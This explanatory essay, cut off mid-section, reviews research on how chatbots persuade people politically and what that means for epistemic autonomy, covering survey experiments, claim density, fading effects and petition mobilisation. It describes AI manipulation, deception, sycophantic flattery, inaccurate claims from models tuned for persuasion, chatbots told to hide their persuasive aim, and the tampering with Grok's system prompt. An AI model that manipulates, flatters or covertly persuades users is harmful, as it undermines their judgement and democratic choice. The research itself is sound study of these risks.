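# Persuasive AI, Political Polarisation and Epistemic Autonomy

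## What epistemic autonomy is and how AI could weaken it

Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to form and revise beliefs through their own judgement of reasons and evidence. Philosophers disagree about what it demands and how valuable it is, and conversational AI has made that disagreement practically important. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to write by training on enormous amounts of text. People ask them about politics, and the answers can change their opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that these systems now persuade people better than expert human persuaders do in written conversation.

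Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change beliefs, attitudes or actions by communication, fair or unfair. A chatbot that persuades someone therefore doesn't necessarily weaken her epistemic autonomy. It does if it changes a voter's mind with a trick, but not if it gives her a good argument, and the two cases can look identical in an opinion poll. Political polarisation complicates this, because people judge an argument partly by which political side it comes from.

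### Thinking for oneself, with help

One old ideal of the autonomous thinker is a person who relies on nobody. Matheson and Lougheed trace several versions of this ideal in *Introduction: Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy*. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker described such a person as one who "takes no one else's word for anything", but she thought any human who tried to live that way would be paranoid or deeply irrational, since nobody has the time or ability to check more than a small part of what they need to know. In *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, Matheson calls the ideal a relic of Descartes's individualism.

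Thomas Scanlon's test, which Matheson and Lougheed also discuss, is more usable. An autonomous person may rely on other people's judgement, but she must have her own reasons to think it is likely to be right and must weigh it against opposing evidence.

Suppose a voter, Nadia, opposes her city council's plan to charge drivers for entering the centre because she expects the traffic to move to her street. A transport engineer tells her that a similar city counted cars on the surrounding streets before and after it introduced a charge, and found fewer afterwards. Nadia cannot repeat the count, but she knows that the engineer has no stake in the decision, asks how similar the other city is, and looks for someone who disputes the figures. She then changes her mind, and her new belief is still her own even though she relied on other people for the facts.

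The same would hold if a chatbot had told her about the count, provided she had comparable reasons to trust it. That condition is harder to meet than it looks, because Nadia knows roughly what an engineer is and what engineers want, but probably has no idea what instructions the chatbot has been given.

Nadia had sound information, she was free to judge it for herself, and she stayed open to better reasons, so a good reply to the engineer could have changed her mind back. Influence can damage each of these three conditions separately.

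Epistemic agency, a related term, is more common in writing about AI. *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) uses it for the control people have over how they form and revise their beliefs. Its example is Claire, who grew up in a racist environment, believes that white people are superior, and later learns that science does not support this. She is free to drop the belief. But suppose that a propagandist targets her on social media, everyone in her feed agrees with her old view, and an AI system keeps showing her correlations between skin colour and success without their causes. Keeping the belief then becomes what Coeckelbergh calls "the cheaper option".

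Coeckelbergh's position requires only that people can step back from a belief and reconsider it, and that their surroundings make this easier or harder. It therefore doesn't conflict with the old objection that nobody chooses their beliefs (you can't decide to believe that it is raining, for example). Many writers use "agency" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, but it is useful to distinguish them, because someone could have plenty of control over her beliefs and use it to believe whatever is most comfortable. She would then have agency without much autonomy.

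### Why democratic theory depends on it

Some theories of democracy require little of citizens beyond voting every few years, while others require them to deliberate by giving each other reasons and listening to the replies. Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI*, argues that both kinds presuppose citizens with some control over their political beliefs. A vote is supposed to express what the voter thinks. If a regime has brainwashed her, her vote expresses the regime's opinion instead, even if the votes are counted honestly. Deliberation fails in the same way, because the participants would be defending positions that someone else had planted in them.

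*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) raises a further worry specific to the deliberative version, which is that an AI system could manufacture consensus by persuasion. The paper warns that such agreement would lack the civic learning that makes agreement valuable and, in the end, binding. On this view, it matters that people deliberate for themselves, even when they would have reached the same conclusion.

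An AI system can interfere with a person's epistemic autonomy even when nobody is using it for propaganda. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots report the positions of political parties, separates three ways in which a single answer can undermine a citizen's agency. Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot where a party stands on a policy. The answer may get the position wrong. It may report the position correctly but in approving or disapproving words. Or it may present a vague and contradictory manifesto as a firm commitment, which leaves Nadia more certain than the evidence justifies.

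Coeckelbergh adds that, more slowly, people may stop trusting their own ability to tell true from false when AI can fake anything, and then leave that judgement to machines or the experts who run them. This is a conceptual argument with little measurement behind it. He also concedes that one-sided newspapers and television undermined epistemic agency long before AI, and wonders whether the knowledge basis of democracy was ever strong enough. Because citizens never met the ideal of epistemic autonomy, it is more useful to compare AI with the leaflets, broadcasts and conversations it displaces.

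### Four routes to a changed mind

Much of this research uses vocabulary from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind. They distinguish persuasion from coercion, which uses threats or other incentives that nobody could resist, and from exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. They divide persuasion into two forms. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

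Suppose someone has instructed a chatbot to win Nadia's support for the charge. If it describes the traffic count, names the source, admits the weak points and answers her questions, it is using rational persuasion, and her autonomy is intact. A fair process can still lead her to the wrong conclusion. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded by good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

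Now suppose the chatbot has learned that Nadia's son has asthma. It brings him up in every message, describes him struggling for breath, and urges her to sign a petition tonight, before she has looked into the issue. Each sentence could be true, but this is still manipulation, because it undermines her judgement by using fear to stop her weighing her son's asthma against other considerations. The emotion itself is not the problem, since his asthma is a good reason to care about traffic, and El-Sayed and colleagues accept that sound deliberation takes feelings into account.

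Deception doesn't require such pressure. The chatbot might invent a study, or it might cite the two cities where side-street traffic fell and leave out the four where it rose. El-Sayed and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation, but it damages Nadia's information rather than her reasoning. She can reason flawlessly from what she has heard and still arrive at a false belief. The difference also matters for defences. A fact-checker would catch the invented study but not the frightening messages, and might miss the selective list of cities if they checked each claim separately.

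Temptation differs from the others because it may involve no falsehood, pressure or plan. It works by offering content or beliefs that a person finds attractive, whatever their merits. Suppose Nadia still opposes the charge and finds a chatbot that praises her for seeing through it. She enjoys the praise, keeps coming back, and talks less to the neighbour who disagrees. Language models have a known tendency to flatter and agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, trace it to training in which human raters tend to reward replies that echo their own views. Nadia loses openness, because her belief now rests on how pleasant it is to hold, and a better argument would not change it even if she heard one.

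El-Sayed and colleagues come closest to describing temptation when they discuss influence that works against a person's reasoned judgement by triggering desires she is aware of. Their definition of manipulation doesn't quite cover Nadia's case, though, because she may see exactly what is going on and prefer it. That makes temptation harder to condemn than a lie, and probably harder to regulate, since adults are normally free to choose agreeable company.

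Real conversations can mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites solid health research and shames the client's body in the same session. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead distinguishes them by whether the target is fully aware of the influence, and reports that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation.

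*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) offers probably the most workable test for telling rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny, whereas manipulation bypasses that scrutiny. The paper also distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always does process harm, because it fails to respect the target's deliberation. It does outcome harm only if it works and the change is bad for the person. If Nadia is frightened into backing a charge that then cleans the air on her street, she has suffered process harm but benefited from the outcome.

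The test relies heavily on scrutiny, which can fail. A chatbot that makes dozens of factual claims in fifteen minutes is engaged in rational persuasion, at least in form, but participants in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues seemed largely unable to tell its accurate claims from its inaccurate ones. Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, has raised the more drastic possibility of AI systems that can argue convincingly for any conclusion. If such systems existed, surviving scrutiny would no longer mean much.

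### Polarisation and political identity

So far Nadia has had no party, but most political persuasion reaches people who lean towards one. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish issue polarisation, where the camps hold sharply different views on policy, from affective polarisation, where they dislike and distrust each other. One can increase without the other. Nadia and her neighbour could disagree completely about the charge and remain friends, or agree about nearly every policy and still despise each other's parties.

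Some of the dislike comes from mistaken beliefs about who is on the other side. Summerfield and colleagues cite a survey in which US Republicans thought 32% of Democrats were LGBTQ, when the real figure was 6%. Democrats thought 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when only 2% did.

Political identity, by contrast, is a person's sense of belonging to a party or camp, whatever they think about single issues. It affects how hard a belief is to give up. Coeckelbergh points out that people's political beliefs form part of the story they tell about themselves, so when Claire drops hers, she is also trying to become a different kind of person. If opposing the charge is part of belonging to Nadia's camp, the engineer's traffic count threatens that belonging as well as her opinion about cars. Her camp may also have taught her in advance to distrust outsiders. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen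 calls such a group an echo chamber, and inside one an opponent's good argument can look like further proof that opponents are deceptive.

Identity also makes people less careful about claims from their own side. An ally's claim is easy for Nadia to accept and usually fits what she already thinks. The philosopher Regina Rini has argued that it can make sense to give more credit to someone who shares your politics when the claim is a political one. By Scanlon's test, a shared party could well be an independent reason to trust someone about what matters, such as whether clean air is worth some inconvenience to drivers, but it is a poor reason to trust them about how many cars went down a street. When people extend that trust from values to facts, they accept an ally's invented figure and reject an opponent's accurate one.

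### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments with a common design. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and then rated the same statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

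A computer randomly assigns people to the groups. With enough people, this evens out age, party, stubbornness and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a difference at the end comes from the conversation. The control group is needed because ratings change even without persuasion, as people reconsider, get bored or answer differently the second time. In many studies, the control group also chats with a chatbot, but about a harmless subject, so that both groups have spent time with one.

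Suppose a thousand people in two groups rate the congestion charge, and both groups start at an average of 50. The average rises to 59 in the group that has a persuasive chat and to 51 in the control group, which chats about cooking. The effect is 59 minus 51, or 8 percentage points (pp).

An average shift of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8 points or that one person in ten moved by 80. It does not mean that 8% of people changed sides, because a voter who moves from 20 to 28 raises the average but still opposes the charge.

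To compare studies that use different scales, researchers usually convert the results to standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the SD of the ratings is 25 points, a shift of 8 points is 8 divided by 25, or 0.32 SD. On a five-point scale with an SD of 1.25, a shift of 0.4 points is also 0.32 SD, so the two effects are the same size relative to how much people differ.

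*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives real examples of converting effects from one unit to another. The study tested persuasion about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, and its control group chatted about autumn. The table shows two of the study's effects in three units.

| Effect in SD | Points on a five-point scale | Change on a yes/no question |
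|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.49 | 21 percentage points |
| 0.034 | 0.05 | 1 percentage point |

The last column needs care because Velez and colleagues treated one of their questions as a hypothetical ballot, counting support as a yes and every other answer as a no. Its percentage points therefore measure the share of people voting yes, whereas points on a 0 to 100 attitude scale measure average movement. A shift of only half a point on a five-point scale went with a fifth of the group ending up on the other side of the line between yes and no. The 95% confidence interval for this estimate, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from about 17 to 25 percentage points.

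The meaning of an effect size depends on what the control group does. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that already favoured one side, so their effects show what a conversation with the AI adds to one-sided reading. This is a stricter comparison than a chat about an unrelated topic.

A shift of 8 points could come from excellent arguments or from lies, and none of these figures distinguishes between the two. To investigate this, Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues in the model's messages and separately measured changes in the beliefs and behaviour of 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. How often the model used such cues did not consistently predict how persuasive it was. The size of an effect is therefore not in itself evidence of whether the persuader used manipulation.

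*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond, so its experiments also asked people whether they would sign a petition. Nadia's rating of the charge, for example, may rise by 8 points without her ever voting on it.

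## How a chatbot changes a political opinion in one conversation

### One conversation, step by step

Suppose Nadia joins one of these experiments and the issue is the congestion charge. She first rates her agreement with several statements in its favour, and her ratings average 30 out of 100. In some versions she also writes down her reason, which is that the traffic will end up on her street.

The chatbot has meanwhile received an instruction that Nadia cannot see. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used such instructions to give the model a position to argue for and a way of arguing. In one version, they simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. In others, they asked it to tell stories, to recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, or to copy deep canvassing, a doorstep technique in which campaigners ask open questions and listen at length.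 The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence.

Nadia types that the charge will only push cars into side streets. Within a second, the chatbot replies with about 300 words. It calls her worry reasonable, then gives her traffic counts from two cities, a figure for asthma admissions, the share of the revenue that goes to buses and a survey result from shopkeepers. She objects that the buses where she lives are useless, and the chatbot writes another 300 words about how bus services changed elsewhere. After six exchanges and 14 minutes, she has read about 1,800 words containing about 37 checkable statements, or one every 23 seconds. These figures are typical of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The number of checkable statements in a conversation is called its claim density.

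Nadia then rates the same statements again, and her average is now 43. This 13-point rise is close to the average effect of a chatbot in the 2026 experiments, after subtracting the change in the control group.

Conversation seems to persuade people more than reading a similar argument does. In the 2025 experiments, a 200-word persuasive message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model added 2.9 points to that effect. For GPT-4.5, the message moved readers by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, a gap of three points is easy to miss without a very large sample, which the GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 experiments had.

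### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues designed the 2025 experiments to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants in Britain. They found that a model's training and instructions could matter more than its size or the tailoring of messages to each voter, though both of these also increased persuasion. Much of the earlier worry had been about those two factors.

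| Change to the chatbot | Added effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Reward model picks each reply (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Reward model picks each reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open-source models) | 0.3, possibly zero |

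Post-training is the training a language model gets after its initial training on text, and it shapes how the model behaves. The experiments included two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which were probably the same size. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, but the researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. Training open-source models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round barely increased their persuasiveness. It worked better to add a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This raised the effect of a small version of Meta's Llama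 from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that small can often run on a laptop, so a group with little money could build a strong persuader without going through a large AI company or its safeguards.

Larger models were more persuasive, most clearly among open-source models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way. Among commercial models, they found no reliable link between size and persuasion. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, which were probably much larger.

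Microtargeting, the tailoring of messages to particular people, became notorious after the firm Cambridge Analytica's claims about the 2016 votes on Brexit and the US presidency. The 2025 experiments tested several methods of tailoring. Some models received the participant's first rating and written explanation, and others also drew on nine personal details, such as age and party. The average gain from tailoring was 0.43 points, and no method gained more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit.

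Tailoring can only make a chatbot more persuasive if different people respond to different arguments, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) notes that researchers dispute how much they do. If the same traffic count persuades both a retired conservative and a socialist student, there isn't much to tailor. Even without knowing anything about Nadia beforehand, a chatbot can respond to what she types, including her worry about her street. The experiments therefore measured how much a profile adds to a conversation that is already fairly personal.

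Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated that the best combination of all these settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for a typical chatbot in the experiments. Among people who had started out disagreeing, the estimated shift was 26.1 points.

### The loss of accuracy

The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. A language model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted any claim that scored above 50 as accurate, a lenient standard that 81% of the claims met.

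Chatbots tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was also more persuasive than the older version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. With the most persuasive combination of settings, a chatbot made 22.5 claims per conversation instead of the usual 5.6, and 30% of them were inaccurate instead of 16%. This amounts to about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with one for the typical chatbot.

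The evidence suggests that the falsehoods are not what persuades people. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims had no extra effect once the total number of claims was taken into account.

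My best explanation for that evidence is that a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of well-supported ones and keep making claims anyway. If so, the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is a weakness of particular models, and better ones could avoid it. There is some evidence for this. Training on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by almost 5 points without making the models less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, although others were far less accurate.

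### Voters in three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested the method during election campaigns. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. The researchers had told the chatbot to be respectful and factual, and to fit its arguments to what the person had said about their politics. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

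Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost 4 points towards her, according to Smithsonian Magazine, while Harris supporters moved less towards Trump. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) also reports double-digit effects for a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. One plausible reason the shifts were smaller in the US presidential race is that Americans had already heard almost everything about Trump. Earlier research on human persuasion found that voters move more when they learn about less familiar candidates.

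Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day, since a shift on a preference scale need not change a vote. In the United States, people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who had talked with the pro-Trump one. The corresponding gaps were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki in Poland.

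Each of these gaps combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so it overstates the effect of either one alone. Comparing people's answers before and after the conversation gives smaller numbers. The pro-Harris chatbot added 2.1 points to her share, and the pro-Carney chatbot added 5.0 to his. The US chatbots also raised their own candidate's supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2 to 3 points, mostly among people who hadn't been certain they would vote.

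Using facts also helped the chatbots persuade voters, though less uniformly than in the policy experiments. When the researchers told the Canadian chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, its effect on the vote for Poilievre fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. They found no clear difference for Carney or for vote choice in Poland. Withholding personal information from the Polish chatbot made no detectable difference to vote choice either.

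The chatbots were told to be truthful whichever candidate they supported, and their claims were mostly accurate. But Vargiu and Nai report that, across the countries and models, claims for right-leaning candidates were substantially less accurate than claims for left-leaning ones. They suspect imbalances in what the models "know". The models may instead have repeated what each campaign was saying, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations. About a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

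Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. It is risky to compare that figure with a chatbot's effect in a different study, because the participants and settings differ. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) therefore compares chatbots with a campaign advertisement in the same survey. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants and tested seven models, all newer than those in the 2025 studies. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the cheaper tuition that state colleges charge residents.

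The chatbots raised the share of people in favour of cheaper tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised support by 13.6 points and an advertisement by an estimated 5.9. The second comparison is weaker because a fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers estimated the advertisement's effect by adjusting a figure from one of their earlier studies. A chatbot also gets several minutes of a person's attention, while an advertisement gets at most one. The results indicate how much a chatbot could persuade voters who gave it their full attention, but not how a campaign could get that attention.

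Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments and Grok 4 was generally the least, with GPT and Gemini in between. Among the four newest models, the most and least persuasive were about 7 points apart (18.7 and 11.8).

### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers against AI

Humans can persuade more effectively than an advertisement does. In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled and highly motivated human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking with a person or a machine.

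Some of the human persuaders were ordinary people from an online survey panel, and others were the top performers in a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 such people. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, and half of them had held around 10,000 or more conversations in their careers. The best tournament winners, debaters and canvassers could win up to £1,000.

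| Persuaders | Number | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI beat every group. The lead over the coached debaters is estimated from their own experiment, where AI did slightly better, so that row has a slightly different total from the others. A few individuals could still have matched or beaten AI despite their group's lower average, so the researchers estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments. The highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points, 4 points below AI.

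Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group.

The coached debaters had spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person. They could pick any moment in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written instead. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance.

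Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages worked much better. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The test changed length and delay together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

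### The evidence on claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive because it makes more claims in a conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. These ratings fell almost twice as much as ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation or felt understood.

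They then compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between the groups (R² = 0.89). Persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 would add about as much as going from 20 to 40. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. AI and humans were about equally persuasive when they made the same number of claims.

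The R² of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it sounds because it comes from 13 averages, and those groups differed in more than how many claims they made. One comparison also fits the theory poorly. The coached debaters made roughly 1.6 more claims than before, a rise of 54%, which implies fewer than five per conversation. Yet they were as persuasive as a slowed AI that made about 12. A debater's claim seems to have been more persuasive than an AI's, so the quality or timing of claims probably matters too.

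Chen and colleagues reused the instruction that had worked best in 2025, which told the model to supply facts, and found no overall benefit. It raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 points to 20.3 but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. They also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Named sources and numbers had no detectable link with persuasion. Urging the person to do something, such as phone a representative, had the strongest positive link, and challenging the person's position had a negative one.

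These results conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues rated the prominence of evidence on a scale from 1 to 5 rather than counting claims, and a chatbot can make many checkable claims without naming a source. They also acknowledge that cause and effect could be reversed. A chatbot may suggest phoning a representative because the person already sounds convinced, and argue harder when the person doesn't. The collapse of GPT-5 is harder to explain away because it came from random assignment. It shows that telling a model to use facts does not reliably make it persuasive. The results of the speed limit, which was also randomly assigned, still provide good support for the broader idea that AI persuades by supplying a lot of information quickly.

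### How long the change lasts

Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, similar to the third that Lin and colleagues found. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in their attitude experiments, and 2,782 of them rated the issues again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

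The researchers hadn't planned this follow-up when they registered the experiments, which makes a chance finding more likely. But it ran much longer than earlier follow-ups, including a two-month one of conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories. An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. Still, 1.9 points is small. If Nadia were typical, she would start at 30, briefly reach 43, and be at about 32 by the following spring.

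A campaign could try to hold its conversations just before a vote, or to repeat them. The effects of repeated conversations may not add up, however, and Velez and colleagues found little effect from eight weeks of stealth persuasion.

### Opinions and actions

A campaign may care more about getting Nadia's signature than about changing her opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which chatbots asked people to sign real petitions on causes such as electoral reform, child poverty and facial recognition. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation. The chatbots had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. They raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in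 the second.

Surprisingly, across 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment, there was no detectable correlation between how far a version changed opinions of the petition and how many signatures it won. The second experiment compared eight strategies and gave the same result. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a chatbot that could mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

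The experiments could have missed a moderate correlation, since one compared only 15 versions and the other only 8, especially as the eight strategies differed little in the signatures they won. But the researchers also found that opinions moved mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signatures came mostly from those who did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. A chatbot that barely changes anyone's mind could therefore still matter to a campaign by getting its sympathisers to act.

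Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a conversation could raise charitable donations. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with a control group, Claude raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

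All of these actions required little of participants, most of whom were paid to have the conversation. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can get people to donate a month's wages or change how they actually vote.

### Whether this is rational persuasion

In the 2025 experiments, facts were more persuasive than any strategy that appealed to identity or values. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. These results appear to be good news for anyone who hopes that citizens respond to reasons. They run against theories of politically motivated reasoning, which hold that people resist facts that threaten their group and so suggest that a persuader should appeal to identity and values instead.

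Participants could hardly tell accurate information from inaccurate. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, with an R² of 0.89 against 0.75.

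This doesn't make the participants irrational, since nobody can verify a traffic count in the middle of a chat. But they had little reason in the experiments to think this source was reliable. They could respond to the content without being able to judge whether it was true.

How worrying this is depends on why more claims persuade more. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Perhaps each claim has a small effect, so that Nadia's opinion shifts slightly with the traffic count, a little further with the asthma figure, and so on. That would be close to ordinary reasoning, provided the claims were true. Or perhaps most claims do nothing, but a longer list is more likely to include the one that matters to her. She might ignore the shopkeepers and change her mind because of her son's asthma. She would still be responding to a reason,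 but a false claim could persuade her as easily as a true one.

People may instead use the number of arguments as a mental shortcut. Nadia may not weigh the 37 claims at all, and simply conclude that anyone with so much to say must have a strong case. The persuader could then succeed by adding filler, which would exploit the shortcut as manipulation does, even if every claim were true. An experiment could test this by adding obviously weak or irrelevant claims to a fixed set of good ones. If people became more convinced, the shortcut would explain at least part of the persuasion.

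The speed of the messages may also leave people too little time to think of objections. If so, AI's effect should have faded faster than that of human persuaders, because opinions that people adopt without much thought usually fade faster. But 14% of AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. This is only weak evidence against the idea that AI merely overwhelms people, because so little of either effect was left to measure.

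Even if everything a chatbot said were true, it would give Nadia only the evidence for its own side. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that the ideal of persuasion by the better argument requires people to consider reliable information about many positions. The fact-checking in these experiments rated each claim separately, so a misleading selection of true claims would have received a perfect accuracy score.

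## How much AI persuasion reaches people in ordinary use

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering everyday questions with comments about South African politics. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes Grok answering a question about a baseball player's salary with a discussion of "white genocide", the claim that white South Africans are victims of genocide. Cheddar reports similar answers to questions about video games and the streaming service HBO. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts.

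A single edit like this can affect every user of a chatbot at once. But users noticed the strange answers immediately, and the answers stopped within hours. The episode doesn't show whether the answers persuaded anyone.

A chatbot can influence what someone does at an election only if they receive its message, accept it, and still feel its effect when they vote. Survey experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to have the conversation. In ordinary life, a voter may never discuss a local issue such as a congestion charge with a chatbot. They may also skim past the one sentence it writes about the charge, or find it convincing in March and forget it by November.

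### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez and colleagues tested a much subtler version of what happened with Grok. In the summer of 2026 they emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled to use a chatbot the researchers had built. The chatbot had web search, voice and images like a commercial product, and people could import a summary of their preferences from the chatbot they already used. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the main experiment, and the researchers randomly divided them into three groups.

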